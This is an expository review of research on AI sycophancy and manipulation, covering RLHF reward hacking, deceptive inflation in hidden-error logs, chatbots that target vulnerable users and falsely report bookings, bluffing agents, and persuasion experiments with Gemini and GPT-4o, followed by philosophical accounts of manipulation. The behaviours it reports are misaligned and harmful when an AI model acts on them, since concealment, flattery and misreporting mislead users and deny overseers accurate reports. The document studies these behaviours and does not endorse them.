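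Whether to serve a person's present or future self is becoming a practical question for AI companions, which may talk to the same person for years. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks whether a companion should cater to what its user wants now or challenge her for her long-term benefit. It cites the 2024 paper on the difficulty of telling legitimate change from undue influence. The 2024 paper's examples are small, with ratings that the researchers chose, and they establish only that each objective can fail. Researchers would need to follow real users as they change to learn how often the objectives conflict and how far apart a person's ratings are before and after a change.

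## Language models trained on users' approval

Companies train chat assistants partly on what people think of their replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The company then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Companies usually fit the reward model by assuming softmax choice, so the more reliably people pick one answer over another, the larger the gap between the two scores. Some companies also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that customers leave in the app.

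### From clicks to ratings

An assistant trained on ratings has the same kind of incentive as a recommender trained on clicks, because both ratings and clicks come from people whose minds the system can affect. But the assistant has far more ways to act on that incentive, since it writes its own text and can flatter, invent evidence or leave out a failure, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender could only choose among three sources of posts. Users also rate an answer after it has affected them, as in the final-reward objective.

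Williams and Carroll point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user reveals a lot about herself in conversation and also rates the reply, so the model can learn tricks that work on only some users. Suppose 2% of raters reward a harmful answer and the other 98% punish it. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the harmful answer raises its average rating only if each reward is more than 49 times as large as each punishment. If it can tell them apart, it gains by giving the harmful answer only to those who reward it, however small that group is. Even an imperfect clue helps. If a phrase is 100 times as common among the 2%, a person who uses it has about a two-in-three chance of being one of them.

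### An evaluator who sees only the log

The person giving the rating may also not know what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log.

Let *G(s)* be the true value of everything that happened, *s*. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees *s*. In Lang and colleagues' model she sees only observations *o*, forms a belief *B(s | o)* about what happened, and prefers one log to another with probability

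$$P(o\succ o')=\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{B(s\mid o)}[G(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{B(s\mid o')}[G(s)]\big)\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is softmax choice applied to what she believes. A reward model trained on her choices learns how good each log looks to her.

In an invented example, an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 3, failure −1, and skipping the installation 0. A hidden failure is worth −2 because the user discovers it later. If the log doesn't mention the package, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance it skipped the installation.

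A second package prints nothing when it installs successfully. The assistant can request a long log that confirms success, but the user dislikes long logs, so success with a long log is worth only 2. If the log shows nothing about this package, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the installation succeeded and a 90% chance that the assistant skipped it.

| Package | What the assistant does | True value | Value to the evaluator |
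|---|---|---|---|
| First | Skips it | 0 | −0.2 |
| First | Installs it with a normal log | 1 | 1 |
| First | Installs it and hides any error | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Second | Skips it | 0 | 0.3 |
| Second | Installs it with a normal log | 1 | −0.35 |
| Second | Installs it with a long log | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the first package, training on her choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the assistant looks better because it makes the evaluator overestimate its work by more than the best policy would. With the second package, the assistant learns to produce the long log. They call this *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating its work.

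More suspicion fixes the first problem, because hiding errors is no longer the assistant's best option once she thinks a silent log is at least 50% likely to conceal a failure. No level of trust fixes the second problem. If she thinks a silent log means success more than one time in six, the assistant does best by skipping the installation.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training on her choices leads to a worse policy than the best one, and the best one would not have looked equally good to her. (They assume that the same events always produce the same log.) Let *J* be a policy's true average value, *J*<sub>obs</sub> its average value to the evaluator, and *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ the average amounts by which she over- and underestimates it. Then

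$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+E^+-E^-$$

Compared with the best policy, the trained policy has a higher *J*<sub>obs</sub> and a lower *J*. So its *E*⁺ is higher (deceptive inflation), its *E*⁻ is lower (overjustification), or both.

The evaluator's mistake is that her belief doesn't depend on what the assistant has learned to do. The judge in the prosecutor example knew how the prosecutor had designed the investigation, so her beliefs were right on average. Similarly, Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew the assistant's exact policy and updated perfectly would score it correctly on average. The evaluator in their model is more like the buyer who keeps trusting the shop's labels after their meaning has changed.

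Designers who know what the evaluator saw and what she believes can only partly correct the reward model. In the first example, a log that reports success looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Her choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two cases, so a reward model could fit the data while giving a huge value to success with hiding switched on. In a small test with four settings, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three, one of which the researchers attribute to luck.

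### Evaluators with three minutes

People can also miss things that are in front of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 35 people to judge a model's answers to questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments). They had three minutes to decide, using the passage, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them. Ten students with Python experience judged programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgments.

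The researchers trained small language models with three rewards. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded the models for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
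|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. With the first reward, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, worse than chance. The trained model was better at inventing evidence and keeping a wrong argument consistent. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so they had not become careless.

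When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The models had about seven billion parameters. The experiment doesn't show how evaluators with more time or skill would have done.

### Finding the vulnerable users

Wen and colleagues' models had no information about who would judge them. Williams and Carroll studied models that could get this information, using simulated users in four kinds of conversation. In the first, users wanted a therapist-like chatbot to support a harmful habit. In the second, they asked whether to try something risky. In the third, they wanted to book a trip or an event, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the failure. In the fourth, they asked political questions.

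The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on these conversations with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that needs good and bad examples rather than paired comparisons. They repeated the process with the new chatbot.

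Within a few rounds, the chatbot was telling users that failed bookings had gone through, which is an example of deceptive inflation. It also left out the dangers of risky choices. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, the chatbot called this a temporary loan and advised her on how to avoid notice.

Most real users would not reward such advice, so the researchers next made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Each conversation came with notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory might store. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. In these conversations, the chatbot learned to single out a vulnerable 2% of users and encourage their habits. It also treated users differently when they differed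 only in their character traits. A definition of manipulation based on exploiting a weakness would need this comparison.

In further tests, half of the users were gameable and the notes didn't call anyone gullible. When the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, the chatbot learned to use the color to tell gameable users from others. When the opening messages were identical and it had to judge from the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. The chatbot therefore didn't need the word "gullible" to target users, but these tests don't show that it could find a 2% minority from conversation alone.

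Two safeguards had mixed results. The first was to add standard safety examples to every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, though they improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy) and toxic language. Those tests were already a poor guide, since the harmful chatbot scored the same as the original when 2% of users were gameable.

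The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. The judge was worse at recognizing this subtler tactic.

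Williams and Carroll acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, since the booking tool fails consistently and users who take a harmful risk enjoy it and give higher ratings. The conversations lasted only one or two replies, and training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show more harm. Williams and Carroll found similar effects in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeting when ratings reward it, but they don't measure how many real users give such ratings. An experiment with real people would be costly and possibly unethical.

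### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally provided some evidence from deployment. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

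The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Even a generally useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores agreement with a false belief at −1 and users' ratings score it at +3. The two cancel out when ratings get a quarter of the total weight, and above that the model is rewarded for agreeing. OpenAI also saw cases where the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did.

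Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. The company went ahead partly because the small group of users who tried the update liked it. That trial measured users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. If the problem came from seeking users' approval, a trial that relied on their approval was unlikely to reveal it. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over behavior problems even when such trials look good.

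This is the company's early assessment of several changes made at once, and the company did not report testing the ratings reward separately. The episode is therefore consistent with the simulations but does not confirm that ratings were the cause.

### Sources of agreement in 2026

Later evidence suggests that users' ratings can reward conversations that are bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by agreeing that others were persecuting her. Severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common severe type, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In separate data from users who left feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than the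 baseline. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it. However, the people who leave ratings may be unusual, and some may like to defer to an assistant.

Preference data as a whole only weakly favor agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgments. In one from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The gap was slightly smaller in Chatbot Arena and close to zero in a third dataset, whose annotators came from five countries. Much of the preference was for agreeing with people who were right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the third dataset's annotators slightly disfavored it.

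Training can amplify a weak preference for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard result that ideal RLHF multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*<sup>η*r*</sup> and rescales, where *r* is the answer's reward and η is the strength of optimization. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and people choose agreement over correction in the ratio 35.5 to 24.9, as in Anthropic's data. Under a softmax model of choice, the reward gap is ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. The trained model then agrees 26% of the time at η = 1 and 60% at η = 5. A model that began at 1% would reach only about 6% at η = 5, so being confident of the facts gives a model some protection. People's preferences about false beliefs may differ from this average in either direction.

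Shapira and colleagues propose the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps RLHF from increasing sycophancy. The penalty leaves in place any sycophancy the model had before RLHF.

Companies increasingly use language models as judges in training, and these judges can also favor sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how a judge's instructions affect the model being trained. They trained a small Llama model using judges told either to emphasize or to play down values likely to make them favor sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasizing these values produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

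The largest effect they measured required no further training. Across 14 models, placing a user's profile directly before her question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points. Conversation history from a different person also raised agreement, so the models were not only adapting to the individual. A penalty applied during training might not prevent this effect if the training conversations contained no profiles. Profiles also supply the kind of information that Williams and Carroll's chatbot used to select which users to mislead.

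## Models and experiments on belief change in conversation

The harm a sycophantic assistant does depends on how people change their beliefs when it agrees with them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model the worst outcome, in which someone becomes certain of an outlandish belief after long conversations with a chatbot. They cite a project that has documented almost 300 such cases, and reports linking serious ones to at least 14 deaths. One accountant came to believe that he lived in a false universe and, on the chatbot's advice, took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Such cases might be explained by the user's poor reasoning, so Chandra and colleagues ask whether a user who reasons perfectly would be safe.

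### A chatbot that agrees with the user

In their example, a woman wonders whether vaccines are safe, which they are. She starts out thinking it equally likely that they are safe or dangerous. In each round she voices an opinion, saying "dangerous" with the probability she currently gives to danger. The bot then looks up two new facts, each of which points to safety with probability 0.6 and to danger with probability 0.4. With probability π it answers sycophantically, choosing the claim that best supports the opinion she just voiced and inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. She updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the bot always reports a random fact.

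Each report multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as catastrophic if she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood, at which point she might cancel a vaccination. This takes 12 more reports of danger than of safety. If she currently gives danger the probability *q*, the chance that the next report points to danger is

$$0.4\,(1-\pi)+\pi q$$

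With an impartial bot (π = 0), the chance that a report points to danger is always 40%, so the evidence pulls her towards the truth. At π = 0.8, the chance starts at 48%. If the first report points to danger, *q* rises to 0.6 and the chance of another such report rises to 56%. The bot amplifies whichever way she leans early on, even though it has no aim of convincing her of anything. When π is above one-sixth, the conversation tends to push her further from the truth once her mistaken belief passes a certain level.

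Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 values of π. The catastrophe rate was near zero for the impartial bot, significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and 50% at π = 1, where the answers contain no information about vaccines. They also tested a bot that can choose which fact to report but can't invent one. If the user says "dangerous", this bot can agree whenever at least one of the two facts points to danger, which happens 64% of the time.

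The table gives the rates that their settings imply for a conversation that could go on indefinitely. Rates within 100 rounds cannot be higher.

| Chance of a sycophantic answer, π | Bot may invent facts | Bot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

Preventing the bot from lying helps a lot, but selected truths can still mislead her. Falsehoods also do less damage when they aren't chosen to match her opinions. A bot that makes up a random claim half the time would lead her to false certainty in 9% of conversations, compared with 31% for one that makes up agreeable claims. As a rough guide to real systems, Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of π between 50% and 70% for leading models.

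### A user who expects flattery

They then warn the user that the bot may be sycophantic. She starts out thinking every value of π equally likely and estimates it from how often the bot agrees with her. This cuts the catastrophe rate sharply. With the bot that may invent facts, the rate stays significantly above the impartial bot's for π between 0.1 and 0.5, then declines, because a bot that nearly always agrees is easy to detect and she stops listening to it. The truthful bot does more damage to a warned user than the bot that may invent facts, because it is harder to detect. Even at π = 1, it agrees with her only 64% of the time when she states the falsehood and 84% when she states the truth, so it looks more like an impartial source.

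But the remaining damage has to be small, because someone who starts from correct probabilities and updates correctly can seldom become certain of something false. If every value of π is equally likely, the warned user's chance of reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, however long she talks. The unwarned user's chance, averaged over the same values of π, is about 28% when the bot can invent facts. Chandra and colleagues compare the warned user to the judge in the prosecutor example, who also knew the strategy used on her. That judge convicted at a probability of 0.5, which let the prosecutor win convictions against many innocent defendants. If she had required 0.99, he could have won convictions against only 30.3% of defendants, nearly all of them guilty.

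Chandra and colleagues conclude that delusional spiraling is not a symptom of lazy or irrational thinking. Their model supports this as far as the user's updating goes, since she weighs each report correctly given her assumptions. But the unwarned user assumes that the bot never flatters, and she would keep assuming this even if it agreed with her 100 times in a row. She makes the same mistake as the buyer who went on trusting a shop's labels after their meaning had changed. Because most of the harm in the model comes from this mistake, the model doesn't refute accounts of manipulation that rest on human error, but it shows that the error can lie entirely in what people believe about the source.

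The model also leaves the user few ways to protect herself. She never asks a neutral question, which would give the bot no opinion to flatter, and never talks to anyone else. Real people have these options, but they may not respond to a warning as she does. The accountant came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him and carried on. In studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed flattery became skeptical, while others accepted or even welcomed it.

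### Claiming confidence to win work

An assistant can also mislead people about its own abilities. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to the user. She can do it herself, which takes effort worth 5 and always works, or pay the agent 2 and risk failure. Delegating is better for her only if the agent's chance of success is above 70%. The agent knows whether the task is easy for it (a 90% chance of success) or hard (30%), and it reports either high or low confidence to her. Some agents report honestly, and the rest say whatever earns them the most fees.

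Suppose that half the tasks are easy, half the agents are honest, and the other agents always claim high confidence. Out of 100 tasks, she hears "high confidence" about all 50 easy ones and 25 of the hard ones. On average, the agent succeeds at 70% of these, which is just enough for her to delegate. If more than half the agents were honest, she would prefer to delegate, even knowing that the rest were bluffing.

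The game lasts two rounds, so an agent that bluffs in the first risks its reputation in the second. Arghal and colleagues prove that the agents still cannot all report honestly in equilibrium. If the user expected honesty, she would blame any failure on bad luck, and bluffing would not hurt an agent's reputation. Where a single failure would lose her trust, a dishonest agent bluffs on every hard task if it cares enough about the current fee. If hard tasks have a 70% chance of failing, it does so when it gives the current fee more than about 41% of the total weight. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. An agent with a strong enough reputation can always bluff, because one failure won't lose the user's trust. Agents may also understate their confidence, since the user sees a result only if she delegates, but in equilibrium this requires her to think that honest agents are a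 minority.

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent. They told it the true chance of success on each task and varied its reputation and how much the current fee mattered, for 100 combinations. It claimed high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of those it would probably fail. Where the theory predicts that an agent would always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It seems to have bluffed less than predicted because it underestimated the user's trust. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that she would delegate after a confident report, when in fact she was certain to delegate.

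In a second test, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to estimate its chance of being right. When asked directly, it was 82% confident on average and right 73% of the time. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy nearly doubled, from 10 points to 19. Its confidence also became less informative. Answers it was at least 90% confident in were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time within it.

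Arghal and colleagues used the bluffing rates from the first test to calculate the user's loss. If she believes every report, she loses 68% of what she would gain from an honest agent. If she knows exactly how the agent reports and responds as well as possible, she still suffers 71% of that loss, because she can no longer learn from the reports which tasks are hard. Warning the user has the same limit in the delusional-spiral model. When the bot flatters constantly, the warned user avoids false certainty by ignoring it, but she never finds out whether vaccines are safe.

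Both papers represent users as formulas. Arghal and colleagues also told their model, in the description of the game, that it would profit from being hired, so their tests don't show how often assistants bluff without being told this.

### Experiments with people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. They rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after either talking to the model for at least five exchanges or reading a set of cards.

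The cards and the model both argued for one side. In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it not to deceive or invent information. In another, they also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many people who started on the other side crossed the midpoint to the promoted side.

| Topic | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
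|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For the model that the researchers told to manipulate, these correspond to odds ratios of about 2.1, 3.4 and 1.4 compared with the cards. Effects on behavior were smaller. About 60% of those who discussed investments with the model staked some of a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards. About 40% of those who discussed a policy with it agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34%. Donations to a campaign group and interest in trying or asking about a supplement did not differ significantly. Results also differed between countries, mostly between India and the other two.

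These figures measure how much more persuasive a conversation was than a few one-sided cards. They don't show that people ended up worse off, since neither fund was the wrong choice, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking about the funds may have helped people understand them. The supplement results are hard to interpret too, because the cards there were written as focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive.

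*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 participants each worked through three requests from an imaginary user, either about purchases or about emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend. Each request came with four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be best. When the user wanted a fitness tracker, the other three were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

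A third of the participants got a neutral assistant, a third got one with a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and a third got one with the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature. The researchers counted a decision as a negative shift if the participant moved to a harmful option.

| Decisions | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
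|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two purchase figures.) The differences from the neutral assistant have effect sizes of 0.64 to 0.68 by Cohen's *h*, which measures the gap between two proportions. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The ratings are a cleaner measure than negative shifts, which include moves from one harmful option to another. For purchases, the best option's average rating rose from 6.2 to 7.2 with the neutral assistant and fell from 6.4 to 5.8 with the assistant that had a hidden goal. The effect also held in an analysis that accounted for each person making three decisions.

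These participants were choosing for someone else, with none of their own money at stake, and may have deferred to the assistant more readily than they would in real life. Among those discussing purchases, 87% called the assistant with the hidden goal helpful. Only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% with the added strategies.

### Tactics and how far people move

Both experiments suggest that a system's use of manipulative tactics is a poor guide to its influence. Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model being tested was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when that model was given only a goal. Yet people changed sides almost equally often, 49% and 46% of the time. In Sabour and colleagues' study, the list of strategies made no significant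 difference to what people chose.

In Akbulut and colleagues' data, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, and the model may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting.

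The tactic counts are uncertain. The checking model's labels matched those of experts on 95% of clear examples but matched those of human raters on only 57% of a harder set, and people also disagreed about what counts as a tactic. When language models played the participants, the checking model found tactics in 64.5% and 22.3% of replies, more than twice the rates with real people. Tests on simulated users may therefore overestimate how often chatbots would manipulate real people.

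People in both experiments may have been swayed mainly because they thought the assistant was on their side. If so, an assistant with a hidden goal can exploit that trust without pressure, which adds little or reveals the manipulation. But neither experiment varied what people believed about the assistant's aims. The assistant given only a hidden goal could also have used tactics unprompted, so the groups may have differed less than their instructions did.

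### Predicting belief change

*The Hidden Puppet Master* tests whether automated methods can predict how far a conversation will shift someone's belief. Participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o. The researchers then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasiveness on the conversations. The methods' scores did not correlate with how far participants' ratings had moved.

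Asking language models to predict the change worked better. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5 and so accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation between people. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. A company could use such predictions to flag conversations for review, but they would be unreliable for any one person. They also don't show whether the assistant informed or misled the person.

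### What a model of the person would need

None of these experiments fits a model of bounded rationality to people's answers. Akbulut and colleagues compare proportions, Sabour and colleagues use a regression on traits such as self-esteem and trust in AI, and the predictions in *The Hidden Puppet Master* come from language models. Chandra and colleagues and Arghal and colleagues model the user explicitly but have no human data. The most similar methods come from studies outside conversation, in which Dezfouli and colleagues' network learned people's errors in simple games and Allcott and colleagues estimated temptation from phone use.

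Researchers can't identify the error if they measure a person's belief only before and after a conversation. Suppose someone starts at 40% and ends at 77%. She may have heard four independent facts, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.5, and updated correctly. Or she may have heard one such fact four times in different words and counted it each time, when she should have stopped at 50%. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to control how much new evidence each reply contains and ask for her belief after each one. This is difficult when the assistant argues freely, as it did in all three experiments.

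Experimenters would also need to know what the user assumes about the assistant. In the delusional-spiral model, this assumption is her value of π, which they could estimate by telling some participants that the assistant has a goal and measuring how much less those participants' beliefs change. The model also predicts that beliefs should spread apart less over a long conversation if the assistant never learns what the user thinks, because it then can't reinforce her early leanings. This prediction is easy to test.

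To separate limited attention from random error, it would help to increase what people lose by not looking, without changing how the options compare. Only a rationally inattentive person looks more closely when more is at stake. Akbulut and colleagues used a single small bonus for each task, and Sabour and colleagues' participants had nothing to lose.

Finally, the model needs a benchmark. Sabour and colleagues supplied one by designing the best option themselves, which works for a fitness tracker with a stated budget but not for a public policy. A group that received balanced information and had time to study it would provide a benchmark for cases like public policy. Akbulut and colleagues' cards contained arguments for one side, so they can't serve this purpose.

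## Formal definitions compared with philosophical accounts of manipulation

A comparison group with balanced information would show how far an assistant had moved people from a well-informed view, but not whether it had manipulated them, because an honest mistake can also leave people misinformed and a manipulator can lead someone to the right answer. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what separates manipulation from other influence, mostly with human manipulators in mind, and these can be used to check the formal definitions.

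### What philosophers mean by manipulation

The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to convince her with reasons. He could still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgment or threaten to sulk. Most people would call these tactics manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what they have in common.

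One proposal is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The clearest example is an imaginary subliminal message that makes people drink Coke without thinking. Taken this literally, the proposal excludes everything Irving might do, because Tonya still thinks about her decision in every case. A looser version counts any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons, but that covers too much. For example, few would call it manipulation to dress up for a job interview, although one good outfit is hardly evidence of what someone is like at work.

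Moti Gorin objects that manipulators often work through a person's reason. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an example that supports him, though it does so for another purpose. Someone who wants the house cleaned lies to their partner that a parent is about to visit, and the partner draws the sensible conclusion and starts cleaning. Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it subverts the person's thinking. In rational persuasion, according to a passage of his quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the influencer's motives rest on reasons she believes support the behavior, her method aims at those reasons, and the other person comes to act on them. In manipulation, one of these links is missing.

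Others have replied that manipulation undermines reasoning but need not bypass it. Jason Hanna describes it as the intentional use of nonrational means that make someone's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo accepts that manipulators use a person's rational abilities, but says they do so to undermine her efforts to respond to her reasons. She may then fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such accounts are hard to assess until they specify whether the relevant reasons are the ones a person believes she has or the ones she really has, and whether they include moral reasons or only prudential ones.

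Accounts based on trickery are more specific. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a belief falls short of its ideal if it is false, attention if it dwells on what matters less, and an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short in this way. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello, but a teenager who nags a parent for a phone may not, because the parent may believe nothing false and know exactly what the teenager wants.

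Treating manipulation as pressure explains the teenager's case better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who is not convinced that he should take a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset otherwise. This pressure is weaker than coercion because refusing would be awkward and difficult for him, but not overwhelmingly so. However, most philosophers who discuss pressure regard it as only one kind of manipulation, because a skillful lie can manipulate someone without pressure.

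Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) tries to unite these cases by defining manipulation as influence that introduces a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. The liar's victim mistakenly believes something false, and the nagged parent mistakenly acts against his own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. This is the philosophical account closest to the error-based definitions, but its treatment of pressure is questionable, because a parent could reasonably decide that peace at home is worth buying a phone, and then giving in would not be a mistake.

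Definitions of manipulation also depend on who decides what counts as a mistake. Noggle's 1996 account used the influencer's own ideals, so under it a person who sincerely spreads a baseless fear is not manipulating anyone. Werner (2024) argues that an account centered on the influencer must consider whether the influencer's beliefs about the ideal are valid. Noggle's account is harder to apply to software, because a recommender trained on clicks may have no representation of what its users should believe or feel. Applying the account to such a system requires an external standard, which a benchmark provides.

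Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. Secrecy is central to this definition because, they argue, a person who knows about an influence can take it into account like any other. They suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one. They consider nutrition labels harmless but suspect that putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is manipulative, though perhaps justified.

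In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden, using examples from other philosophers. Janice's father disapproves of her trip to New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she cancels it out of guilt. Adams, competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion, openly encourages her to drink. Neither hides what he is doing. Klenk proposes instead that manipulators are careless about whether their method shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulators want. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he now prefers the word "indifference" because a manipulator can plan with great care.

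Klenk's account suits AI systems unusually well because a designer can identify indifference by examining the system's reward. For example, a feed rewarded for each click gets the same reward whether or not the headline is accurate.

Shlomo Cohen doubts that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. On his account, whether an act is manipulative depends on how closely it resembles clear examples in features such as opacity, unwanted effects and the exploitation of weaknesses. If he is right, no single formula can match the ordinary concept, but measuring these features separately could still be informative.

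### Definitions written for AI

Carroll and colleagues' four axes of incentive, intent, covertness and harm let an analyst combine features without settling the philosophical argument. They think a definition that counts any covert and harmful behavior that training rewards, without requiring anything like intent, is too broad, because it would include a harmful message that a system sent by chance while trying out random actions. Adding intent excludes such accidents, but researchers have no agreed way to measure it.

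Covertness also needs a more exact description. A user may know that a recommender chooses her videos but not how it chooses them or what its makers trained it to do. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the same facts matter in every context. As an approximation, they propose measuring how well people understand a system, for instance by testing whether they can predict what it will do.

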